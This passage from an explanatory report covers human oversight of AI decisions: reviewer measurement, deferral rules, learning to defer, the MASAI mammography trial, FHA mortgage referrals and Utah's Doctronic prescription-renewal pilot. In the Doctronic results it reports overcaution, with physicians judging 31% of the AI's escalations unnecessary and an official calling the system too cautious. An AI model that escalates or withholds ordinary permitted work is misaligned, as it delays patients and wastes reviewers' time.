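In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

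Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. With a list of suggestions, they followed the top one 80% of the time. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason this way also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

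Less experienced people do worse with explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant benefit. In Xu's study, explanations made members of the public about 13% more accurate when the AI was right and about 21% less accurate when it was wrong. An explanation is most useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a line on a payslip or a region of a scan.

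None of these trials properly tested training reviewers on the system's known errors, which is a more specific remedy than a course on AI. In Dratsch's experiment, the researchers built the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row, and a new product that starts well could have the same effect by accident. A hospital could instead start with a practice set in which several suggestions are wrong, and show the radiologist each mistake immediately afterwards. This would at least teach radiologists what the system's errors look like, but it could also make them too suspicious, so that they wrongly change more of its correct outputs.

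### Measuring reviewers at work

An organisation cannot assume that its own reviewers will perform like those in an experiment. The simplest thing to measure is how long they spend on each case. Someone who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without a break. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* states that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day, spending less than five minutes on each. If a proper check takes five minutes, 400 cases a day need more than four full-time reviewers.

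An organisation with only one reviewer might do as well by checking fewer cases. At five minutes each, that person could properly review 96 of the 400. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in a random 96, the reviewer would catch about three of the day's 20 errors. Reviewing all 400 would do better only if the reviewer could catch more than about 14% of errors at 72 seconds per case. Checking fewer cases also gives the reviewer fewer chances to change a correct output to a wrong one.

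Time records can show that reviewers had too little time to review properly, but reviewers who take enough time may still review badly. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, can mislead in the same way as the underwriters' agreement rate. The reviewer in the opening example changes 4.9% of outputs and cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. Someone who changed 4.9% of outputs at random would have the same override rate but raise the error rate to 9.4%. Because the override rate counts good and bad changes together, a manager who sets a target for it may just get more bad changes.

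An organisation can measure reviewers' catch rate directly with *planted errors*. It takes cases with known answers, inserts realistic mistakes into the software's output and mixes these cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Neely recommends that any executive who relies on human review use this test and set thresholds at which the software must defer to a person.

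Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires planting enough of them to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. At four planted errors a day, reaching 200 takes 50 working days, so a small team may have to pool its results. The organisation must also be able to reliably remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or borrower. Errors that are too easy to spot will inflate the catch rate, and even realistic ones test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

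*Blind second reviews* can find the others. A second professional decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision, and a senior colleague examines any disagreement. This also shows how often the first reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong decision, which planted errors cannot show. However, it is expensive. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 400 cases will contain only about 20 of its errors. Second reviewers also make mistakes. Even experienced radiologists who check reports miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors.

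Planted errors are therefore better for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, and blind reviews are better for finding unexpected errors and needless changes. An organisation that can use only one method should probably start with planted errors, because a reviewer who misses most of them is unlikely to catch more of the real errors.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who passes these tests at first may fail them years later. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills that they no longer used, and a study of colonoscopy suggests that this can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in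 22.4% in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the evidence for skill loss in colonoscopy rests on this single before-and-after study. Something else, such as the patients or the workload, may have changed over the same months. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off, which would be easier to reverse.

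In either case, if a reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 45% in the opening example, the final error rate would rise from 3.9% to almost 4.7%, even though the software had not changed. The review proposes audits of how well clinicians perform without AI assistance. A hospital could run these audits on old scans with known answers, so that no patient has to go without the AI. It would also learn how good its doctors' independent judgement is, which affects whether asking them to judge first is likely to help.

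### Oversight after launch

All of these measurements have to continue once the software is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The title overstates the evidence, because a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning this in a paper. But a team that had built a careful monitoring system would have had good reason to describe it.

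Figures for hospitals in general are better but not reassuring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not continuously check for *drift*, a gradual change in performance as patients or procedures change.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the deployments started, preparations for data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, but preparations for local testing, staff readiness, monitoring and rules for stopping the system were less complete. Staff were also unsure where to raise disagreements with the AI.

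The monthly audits in Moscow are a good model, but they would be slow to detect a gradual decline in performance. Experts checked 80 scans a month for each service. About 26 of these would typically show bleeding, and the AI would miss about one of those. If its miss rate doubled, the experts would see about two misses a month, and they could need many months to be confident that the increase wasn't due to chance. To find out sooner, a hospital would need to check more scans or choose more of them from patients who turned out to have a bleed.

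## Sending uncertain and unusual cases to a person

A reviewer who has time to check only 96 of 400 cases properly does much more good if those 96 contain most of the software's mistakes. An organisation can try to arrange this with a *deferral rule*, under which the software either decides a case or escalates it. If the software could identify its own mistakes exactly, it would not make them, so every deferral rule relies on imperfect signs that something may be wrong.

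### What triggers an escalation

At the imaginary mortgage lender, any of these might send an application to an underwriter:

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Debt payments exceed 43% of income | Separates applicants at 42.9% and 43.1% |
| Low confidence | The estimated risk is close to the limit for approval | The software can be confident and wrong |
| Conflicting data | Payslips show €4,000 a month, bank statements €2,900 | Two documents can contain the same error |
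| Unfamiliar input | The applicant lives on book royalties | An unusual case can look ordinary |
| High value | The loan exceeds €250,000 | Small errors can add up |
| Request | A caseworker has doubts, or the applicant asks for a person | People may not know that they can ask |

Fixed rules are easy to explain, and anyone can check whether the lender followed them. But they treat people on either side of a cut-off very differently. García and Garriga (2026), in *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, found that US mortgage refusals jump by 7.5 percentage points where an applicant's debt payments reach 50% of income. The jump occurs only with Fannie Mae's software and not with that of its main competitor, Freddie Mac, so a sudden change in borrowers' risk is unlikely to explain it. García and Garriga estimate that the cut-off pushes 40,000 households a year into more expensive loans.

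A confidence trigger can take account of the whole application, but it is reliable only if the software's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the decisions it gives a 10% chance of error are wrong. The lender can test this on old applications, but only for the kinds of applicant that appear among them. Software trained on applications from salaried employees may report high confidence in a wrong decision about a novelist, so the lender also needs a separate check for unfamiliar input.

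A request from a caseworker or applicant can send a case to a person even when the software detects nothing unusual. Organisations often combine several triggers, as Utah does in its pilot of automated prescription renewals.

### A rule for when to escalate

Suppose the software has a probability *p* of getting a case wrong, and a person has a probability *h*. An error costs *L*, and a review by the person costs *c*. If the software decides, the expected cost is p × L. If the person decides, it is h × L + c. Escalating is worthwhile when the software's expected cost is higher:

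p × L > h × L + c

Dividing both sides by L gives the deferral rule:

p > h + c/L

If the person is wrong 4% of the time, a review costs $40 and an error costs $2,000, the software should escalate cases where its own chance of error is above 6%. That is the person's 4% plus the 2% ($40 / $2,000) needed to cover the review. If the software has a 10% chance of error, leaving the case with it costs $200 on average. Sending the case to the person costs $80 in expected errors and $40 for the review, so escalating saves $80. If the software's chance of error is 5%, it should keep the case even though the person is more accurate, because the review would cost $40 and reduce the expected cost of errors by only $20.

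The threshold falls to 4.2% if an error costs $20,000 and rises to 14% if it costs $400, so a single cut-off will be wrong for many cases. The threshold also depends on how often the person gets that kind of case wrong. If underwriters are wrong about 12% of self-employed applicants, the threshold for those applicants is 14%. The software should then decide a case itself when it has a 13% chance of being wrong, because an underwriter is almost as likely to make a mistake.

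If wrong approvals and wrong refusals have different costs, the lender has to estimate the probability and cost of each separately. If underwriters tend to follow the software's answer, *h* moves towards *p*, and the lender pays for reviews that change little.

### More cases than reviewers

A lender with three underwriters has a fixed number of review hours, and more cases may pass the threshold than they can review. If so, the lender should rank cases by expected benefit per hour of review, where the expected benefit is (p − h) × L − c. In this example, reviewing costs $2 a minute.

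| Reason for doubt | *p* | *h* | *L* | Review time | Benefit per case | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 30% | 25% | $2,000 | 20 minutes | $60 | $180 |
| Incomplete debt record | 12% | 4% | $2,000 | 20 minutes | $120 | $360 |
| Large loan | 8% | 4% | $10,000 | 60 minutes | $280 | $280 |

The lender should escalate applications with incomplete debt records first, because a phone call often settles them. If it escalated the least certain cases first, underwriters would start with applications that show irregular incomes, and reviewing those is the worst use of their time.

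The lender still has to decide what happens to the cases that no reviewer gets to. If it lets the software decide them, it accepts some errors that would have been worth paying a reviewer to prevent. If only a person may refuse an application, those that might be refused have to wait for a reviewer.

This problem is severe for banks trying to detect money laundering, because their software can raise far more alerts than staff can investigate. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and works six productive hours a day, which allows 18 alerts a day. At hypothetical transaction volumes, its machine-learning system reduced the alerts to a number that a small team could handle, but at that setting it caught only about 3.8% of the laundering.

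*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports better-looking results from a month of live use with three analysts. The share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, while the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. That implies a large improvement, from 129 useful alerts to about 269, but the share of useful alerts does not measure how much laundering the system missed.

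### Learning to defer

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should reject an input instead of guessing. His rule compares the program's chance of error with a fixed penalty for rejection, which amounts to setting *h* to zero in the formula above. This is reasonable for a program that reads printed letters, because a person will read nearly every rejected letter correctly. It is less reasonable when the rejected cases go to doctors or underwriters, who make more mistakes.

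In 2018, David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, which trains software to take account of the person who will receive the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a classifier, which gives an answer, together with a rule for deferring. The training data contain the right answer to each past case and the person's answer. The aim is to minimise the errors of the software and the person together:

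joint error rate = share of all cases that the software keeps and gets wrong + share that it defers and the person gets wrong

Ignoring the time and money that reviews take, the best rule is to send a case to a person whenever they are more likely to be right than the software's best answer. Suppose software gives its diagnosis a 70% chance of being right on each of two brain scans, one taken after surgery and one blurred by movement. Radiologists are right about 95% of post-surgical scans and 60% of blurred ones. A rule based only on the software's confidence would treat the two scans identically, while a rule that also models the radiologists' errors would send them the post-surgical scan and leave the blurred one to the software.

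Joint training can also change what the software learns. A simple program that cannot handle every kind of applicant should concentrate on those it will decide itself. If underwriters assess self-employed applicants well, the program's weakness with them matters little. More flexible software gains less from concentrating this way, because it can learn to handle the other applicants too.

The joint error rate is hard to minimise directly because a tiny adjustment to the software usually changes no answers, and so doesn't show which adjustments would help. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother quantity, called a *surrogate loss*, and try to prove that this also minimises the errors. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first surrogate with such a guarantee for learning to defer, but the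 guarantee assumes that the software can represent any rule. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a surrogate for more limited software that finds a combination with no errors if one exists, which earlier surrogates could miss.

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and doesn't analyse the scan itself. It compares the AI's scores and clinicians' opinions with the eventual diagnoses in past cases, learns at which scores the clinicians were more reliable, and sends new cases with those scores to a clinician. In a hypothetical test on old UK breast-screening records (Google DeepMind, 2023), CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with an arbitrator, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' work by 66%. Because the test used past decisions, it cannot show how radiologists would perform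 if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

In more recent work, such as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the software can choose between several experts according to their accuracy and cost. A lender might send simple doubts to a junior underwriter and harder ones to a specialist. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the probability of each answer separately from each expert's chance of being right. This is close to estimating *p* and *h* and comparing them, and it gives an organisation two numbers it can check.

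*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) points out that learning to defer normally assumes that the experts are fixed. Real reviewers get tired, gain experience and fall behind. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) those with backlogs. Both problems matter, but the best evidence that sorting cases works in a real health service comes from a much simpler rule.

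### One radiologist or two

Breast-screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the mammograms that needed only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening.

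In the AI-supported group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whether to clear each woman or recall her for more tests.

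If one mammogram in ten scores 10 and only those are read twice, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction. The trial's interim analysis found a 44% reduction, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

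| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, which it narrowly did.

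The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, and another 82 appeared later as interval cancers. The figures for standard screening were 262 and 93. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more optimistic interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

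The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking suspicious areas. It also tested only one AI system with one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Still, a large randomised trial in which reading fell by 44% without a detectable increase in harm is much better evidence than most deferral rules have.

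ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI only to add cases for further review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A low score never removed the second radiologist, but this design doesn't reduce the radiologists' initial reading.

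### Referring risky mortgages to an underwriter

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures US lenders against losses on mortgages. It insured 876,502 mortgages in the 2025 financial year, according to ICBA's *FHA insured 876k mortgages in 2025* (2026). The FHA's algorithm, TOTAL, scores nearly all applications and returns either "Accept" or "Refer". An underwriter must assess every referred loan, and lenders may not approve or refuse any loan based solely on TOTAL's assessment, according to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*. Lenders must also send some accepted applications to manual review.

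In April 2013, the FHA began requiring TOTAL to refer anyone with a credit score below 620 whose debt payments exceeded 43% of income, however strong the rest of the application was. An underwriter would then collect more documents and let the applicant explain how they would repay, which could take several weeks. The FHA dropped this requirement in August 2016.

In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang found that among borrowers with low credit scores, the share of loans above the 43% line rose from 8 or 9% to nearly 37% within the next five months. Some of these borrowers would previously have borrowed less to stay under the line, but the number of loans to low-score borrowers also rose by an estimated 10.3%. They found no significant rise in the share of comparable borrowers who fell 90 days behind on payments within two years.

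The manual reviews had therefore kept out many people who would have repaid about as reliably as those who got loans. In the formula's terms, the underwriters' extra information does not seem to have made *h* much lower than *p* for most of these applicants, and *c* included weeks of waiting.

A shortage of underwriters does not explain this well, because lending grew more in places where lenders were less busy. It also grew more at banks (16%) than at other lenders (11%). Gao and colleagues think banks worry more about regulators. The FHA could hold a lender liable if it found underwriting mistakes on a loan that failed. An underwriter whose employer pays for bad approvals but not for bad refusals has good reason to refuse a borderline applicant.

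Removing the rule raised lending by 11% among White borrowers and 1% among Black borrowers, and by 14% among higher-income borrowers and 4% among lower-income borrowers. In Gao and colleagues' model, lenders' approvals account for 32% of the racial gap, and differences in demand account for most of the rest.

Similar borrowers were no more likely to fall behind than before, but the FHA now had more high-risk borrowers. Gao and colleagues estimate that this raised the overall delinquency rate by 1.61% in relative terms, or about a tenth of a percentage point. The FHA blamed the rule's removal for part of a significant increase in higher-risk loans, and in March 2019 it began referring more of them to underwriters again (FHA, 2019).

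Many small lenders refuse to do manual underwriting because the loans are harder to sell, according to Banker & Tradesman. If a lender has nobody to review referrals, a referred loan is in effect refused. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019) reported that analysts expected many of the referred loans never to receive FHA insurance. However, Gao and colleagues found that FHA's 2019 change had only a small effect on lending to the group the old rule covered.

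### Errors that never reach the queue

A confidence-based rule cannot catch a mistake that the software makes with confidence. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system with the same 1-to-10 scale scored 252 of 1,254 breast cancers below 10, including 26 with the lowest score. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read those 252 mammograms.

Having only one reader could mean missing some cancers. Radiologists had found 69 of the 252 cancers at screening, but in 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram. With a single reader, finding each of those 21 cancers would have depended on which radiologist read the mammogram, although the AI's marks might have helped the radiologist see it.

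A newer version of the software may not solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The share of cancers scoring 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among those radiologists had found at screening, but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers, which they had missed.

TOTAL has a similar limitation. Hoffberg and Reeder, in *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, looked at nearly 5.8 million approved loans, of which 7.8% failed. The lowest-scoring tenth contained between 16% and 30% of the failed loans, depending on the version. If the FHA had sent that whole tenth to underwriters, at least 70% of the failed loans would still have gone unreviewed. Underwriters could not have prevented all of the failures, since many borrowers default because they lose their jobs.

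Missing data can also make a case look safe. If a credit file lists no debts because a lender failed to report one, the software may treat the applicant as debt-free. The simplest protection is a fixed rule that sends any case missing a required document to a person before the software scores it. Missing outcomes are harder to handle. Hoffberg and Reeder point out that most applicants the FHA does not approve never take out an FHA loan, so its own records cannot show how many would have repaid.

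A threshold can also become unsuitable as conditions change. When interest rates rise, payments on a new mortgage take up more of an applicant's income, so people cross a 43% or 50% threshold without borrowing more or earning less. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) found that US lenders refused 12.2% of home-purchase applications in 2021 and 15.7% in 2023, after rates had risen sharply. A lender that kept the same referral threshold would have sent its underwriters a larger share of applications over that period.

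### Overloaded reviewers

Suppose the underwriters can review 100 cases a day and the deferral rule sends them 110. After 20 working days, 200 cases are waiting, and each new applicant waits two days for a review. If the underwriters hurry instead, halving the cost of a review to $20 but doubling their error rate to 8%, the threshold in the original example rises from 6% to 9%. The software should then decide the cases between 6% and 9% itself. A manager who responds to a bad week by escalating more cases may therefore increase the number of errors.

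Even with enough time, underwriters who see only escalated cases will probably make more mistakes than they did on a normal mix, because the cases are harder. So the lender has to measure *h* on escalated cases, or it will set the threshold too low. Over time, the underwriters may forget what an ordinary application looks like, which makes an odd one harder to recognise.

A lender whose software decides most applications alone can mix a random sample of those applications into the underwriters' queue without telling the underwriters which ones. If the software decides 5,000 applications a month, a 2% sample adds 100 cases. With an error rate of 1%, the sample would contain about one mistake a month. If a faulty update raised the rate to 10%, the underwriters would have about ten chances to notice the problem in the first month.

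## Reducing human review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

An organisation that plans to check only a sample of its software's decisions can start by reviewing all of them, then review fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is testing this approach with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The service opened in January 2026 and charges patients $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

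State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend some state rules so that a company can test a product. It set the terms for Doctronic's test in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the office, the company and the state's licensing division all signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

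### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure has no refills left on her prescription for amlodipine. Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps:

1. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches hers.
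3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case.
4. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
5. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.
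6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

A case can reach a physician in three ways. The software escalates cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information, or involve a possible complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can also send any renewal to a Doctronic physician, which helps when neither the software nor the patient has noticed a problem.

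A failure to read the label or match the name bypasses all three. The software tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. This is a sensible precaution against fraud, but someone who has recently changed their surname could lose access to the service without any clinician considering the request.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
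|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The biggest change comes between phases one and two, when the software moves from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Physicians still read every case in phase two, but this is *retrospective review*, which checks outputs after they have taken effect, so a patient may already have taken the pills. The state has said this review must happen soon after the software issues the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

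Reports differ on how many cases each phase covers. Nonalgorithmic describes physicians reviewing the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The signed agreement first covers 250 patients across all medicines, then requires review of every renewal for the next 1,000. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, gives the same numbers. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the rule may have changed since.

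The agreement lists drugs in at least nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before phase two.

### What 250 safe renewals would show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in phase one, one for each patient, and find no harmful errors. Harmful errors could still be fairly common. If their true rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

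If 1.2% of renewals had a harmful error, the chance of finding none in 250 cases would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. So 250 cases without a harmful error rule out a rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 rule out a rate above about 0.3%. If the service grew to 10,000 renewals a month, those rates would mean 120 and 30 harmful errors a month.

These limits assume that physicians recognise every harmful error. If they recognise only 60%, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%.

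The limits also apply to all the medicines combined. If 2% of requests are for blood thinners, the first 250 would include only five of them. Five cases without a harmful error are compatible with a harmful error rate as high as 45%, so even a phase one with no errors could provide almost no evidence about some of the most dangerous drugs on the list.

In phase three, physicians may not see the errors at all. Suppose a month contains 20 harmful errors and physicians review a random 5% of renewals. There is a 95% chance that the sample will miss any given error, so the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance that it includes at least one is 64%. A 10% sample would raise the chance of including at least one to 88%. But if physicians recognise only 60% of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one in a 5% sample falls to 46%.

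Over three such months, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one harmful error rises to 95%, but by then 60 harmful errors have occurred.

Doctronic could find more of the dangerous errors with the same number of reviews by concentrating on the riskiest drugs. If it handles 2,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 100 reviews. If 40 of the renewals are for blood thinners, a random sample will include about two of them. Physicians could instead review all 40, along with a random 60 of the remaining 1,960. They would learn much more about the risky drugs and slightly less about the safer ones.

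### Moving forward and moving back

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set a score required to enter the next phase. Utah was more specific in a later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. According to a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's software must have physicians' agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

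A pass mark set in advance makes it harder for a company or an enthusiastic regulator to decide afterwards that the results were good enough. But an agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight. Software could pass Legion's first test after renewing blood thinners for four patients with internal bleeding, yet fail it for skipping five unimportant questions. A better rule would set a separate, much stricter limit for harmful errors. It would also require a minimum number of cases for each group of drugs with similar risks, and reviewers who do not work for the company.

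The rule should also cover updates. If Doctronic changes its software after phase one, the evidence from that phase applies to the old version. Restarting the count after every small change would discourage useful corrections, so the company might test minor updates on stored cases first and return to phase one only for major ones. A new medicine should start in phase one, even if the system has handled others well.

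Utah can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but nothing in the agreement automatically returns it to an earlier phase. A rule could require physicians to review every renewal before it is issued again if they found a single harmful error in a monthly sample of 100. This rule would trigger in about 10% of months if the true rate of harmful errors were 0.1%, and in about 63% if the rate rose to 1%. Some of these returns to full review would be unnecessary, but that seems reasonable in exchange for reacting quickly. Doctronic would also need enough physicians on call to resume reviewing every case, or patients would wait for their medicines whenever the rule triggered.

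### Results so far

In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Most of the results come from Doctronic or its physicians.

| Result | Period | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28% | First five months | Doctronic; the state published the data |
| A physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals | First five months | Doctronic's physicians |
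| At least one of two physicians agreed with 97% | First five months | Doctronic's physicians |
| Physicians considered 31% of clinical escalations overcautious | First five months | Doctronic's physicians |
| 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600 | January to September | Doctronic, in data reported to the state |
| 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, with both reviewing physicians disagreeing with the AI | Reported in October | Reviewing physicians, whose employer Nonalgorithmic does not identify |

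The last two rows come from Nonalgorithmic's summary of an investigation that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. The earlier figures appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare.

The 97% figure that Doctronic has publicised is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure behind it could only raise the score. When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and it counted as agreement if the second thought the renewal was appropriate. No second physician reviewed the 91% that the first had approved. If one had also questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the renewals. Neither 91% nor 97% would pass Legion's first test, although Legion's software handles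 a narrower range of drugs.

The company has a reasonable defence. Physicians often disagree about when to ask for another test, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that they agreed with the software as often as with each other. Much of their disagreement with the software may therefore reflect differences between doctors rather than its mistakes.

The 13 flagged renewals are more worrying because both physicians rejected the software's decision. The renewals might not have injured anyone, and physicians in phase one can stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. But in phase three, a 5% sample would have had only about a 49% chance of including at least one of the 13.

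The AI completed under 26% of requests, which seems hard to reconcile with the 72% it recommended for renewal. The 72% may leave out requests that stopped before the AI reached a decision, for instance because a patient failed the identity check or gave up. More than 1,700 requests ended some other way, and it matters a lot whether those patients got their medicine from a physician or went without.

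Doctronic has also reported no adverse events. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. The state has since started its own review of the company's data with ten volunteer clinicians.

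Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, thinks the software has been too cautious and has often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Removing the escalations that physicians considered overcautious would cut the escalation rate from 28% to about 19%. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But a less cautious setting would probably also let through some cases that a physician should see, so Doctronic should make the change while physicians still review every renewal.

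### The medical board's demand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members wrote to the state on 20 April 2026, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the medicine. The board's chair, Alan Smith, has given the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

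The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The department promised that the software would have to show consistent safety before phase two, and invited the board to examine the data. Boyd's office later set up a joint working group with the board.

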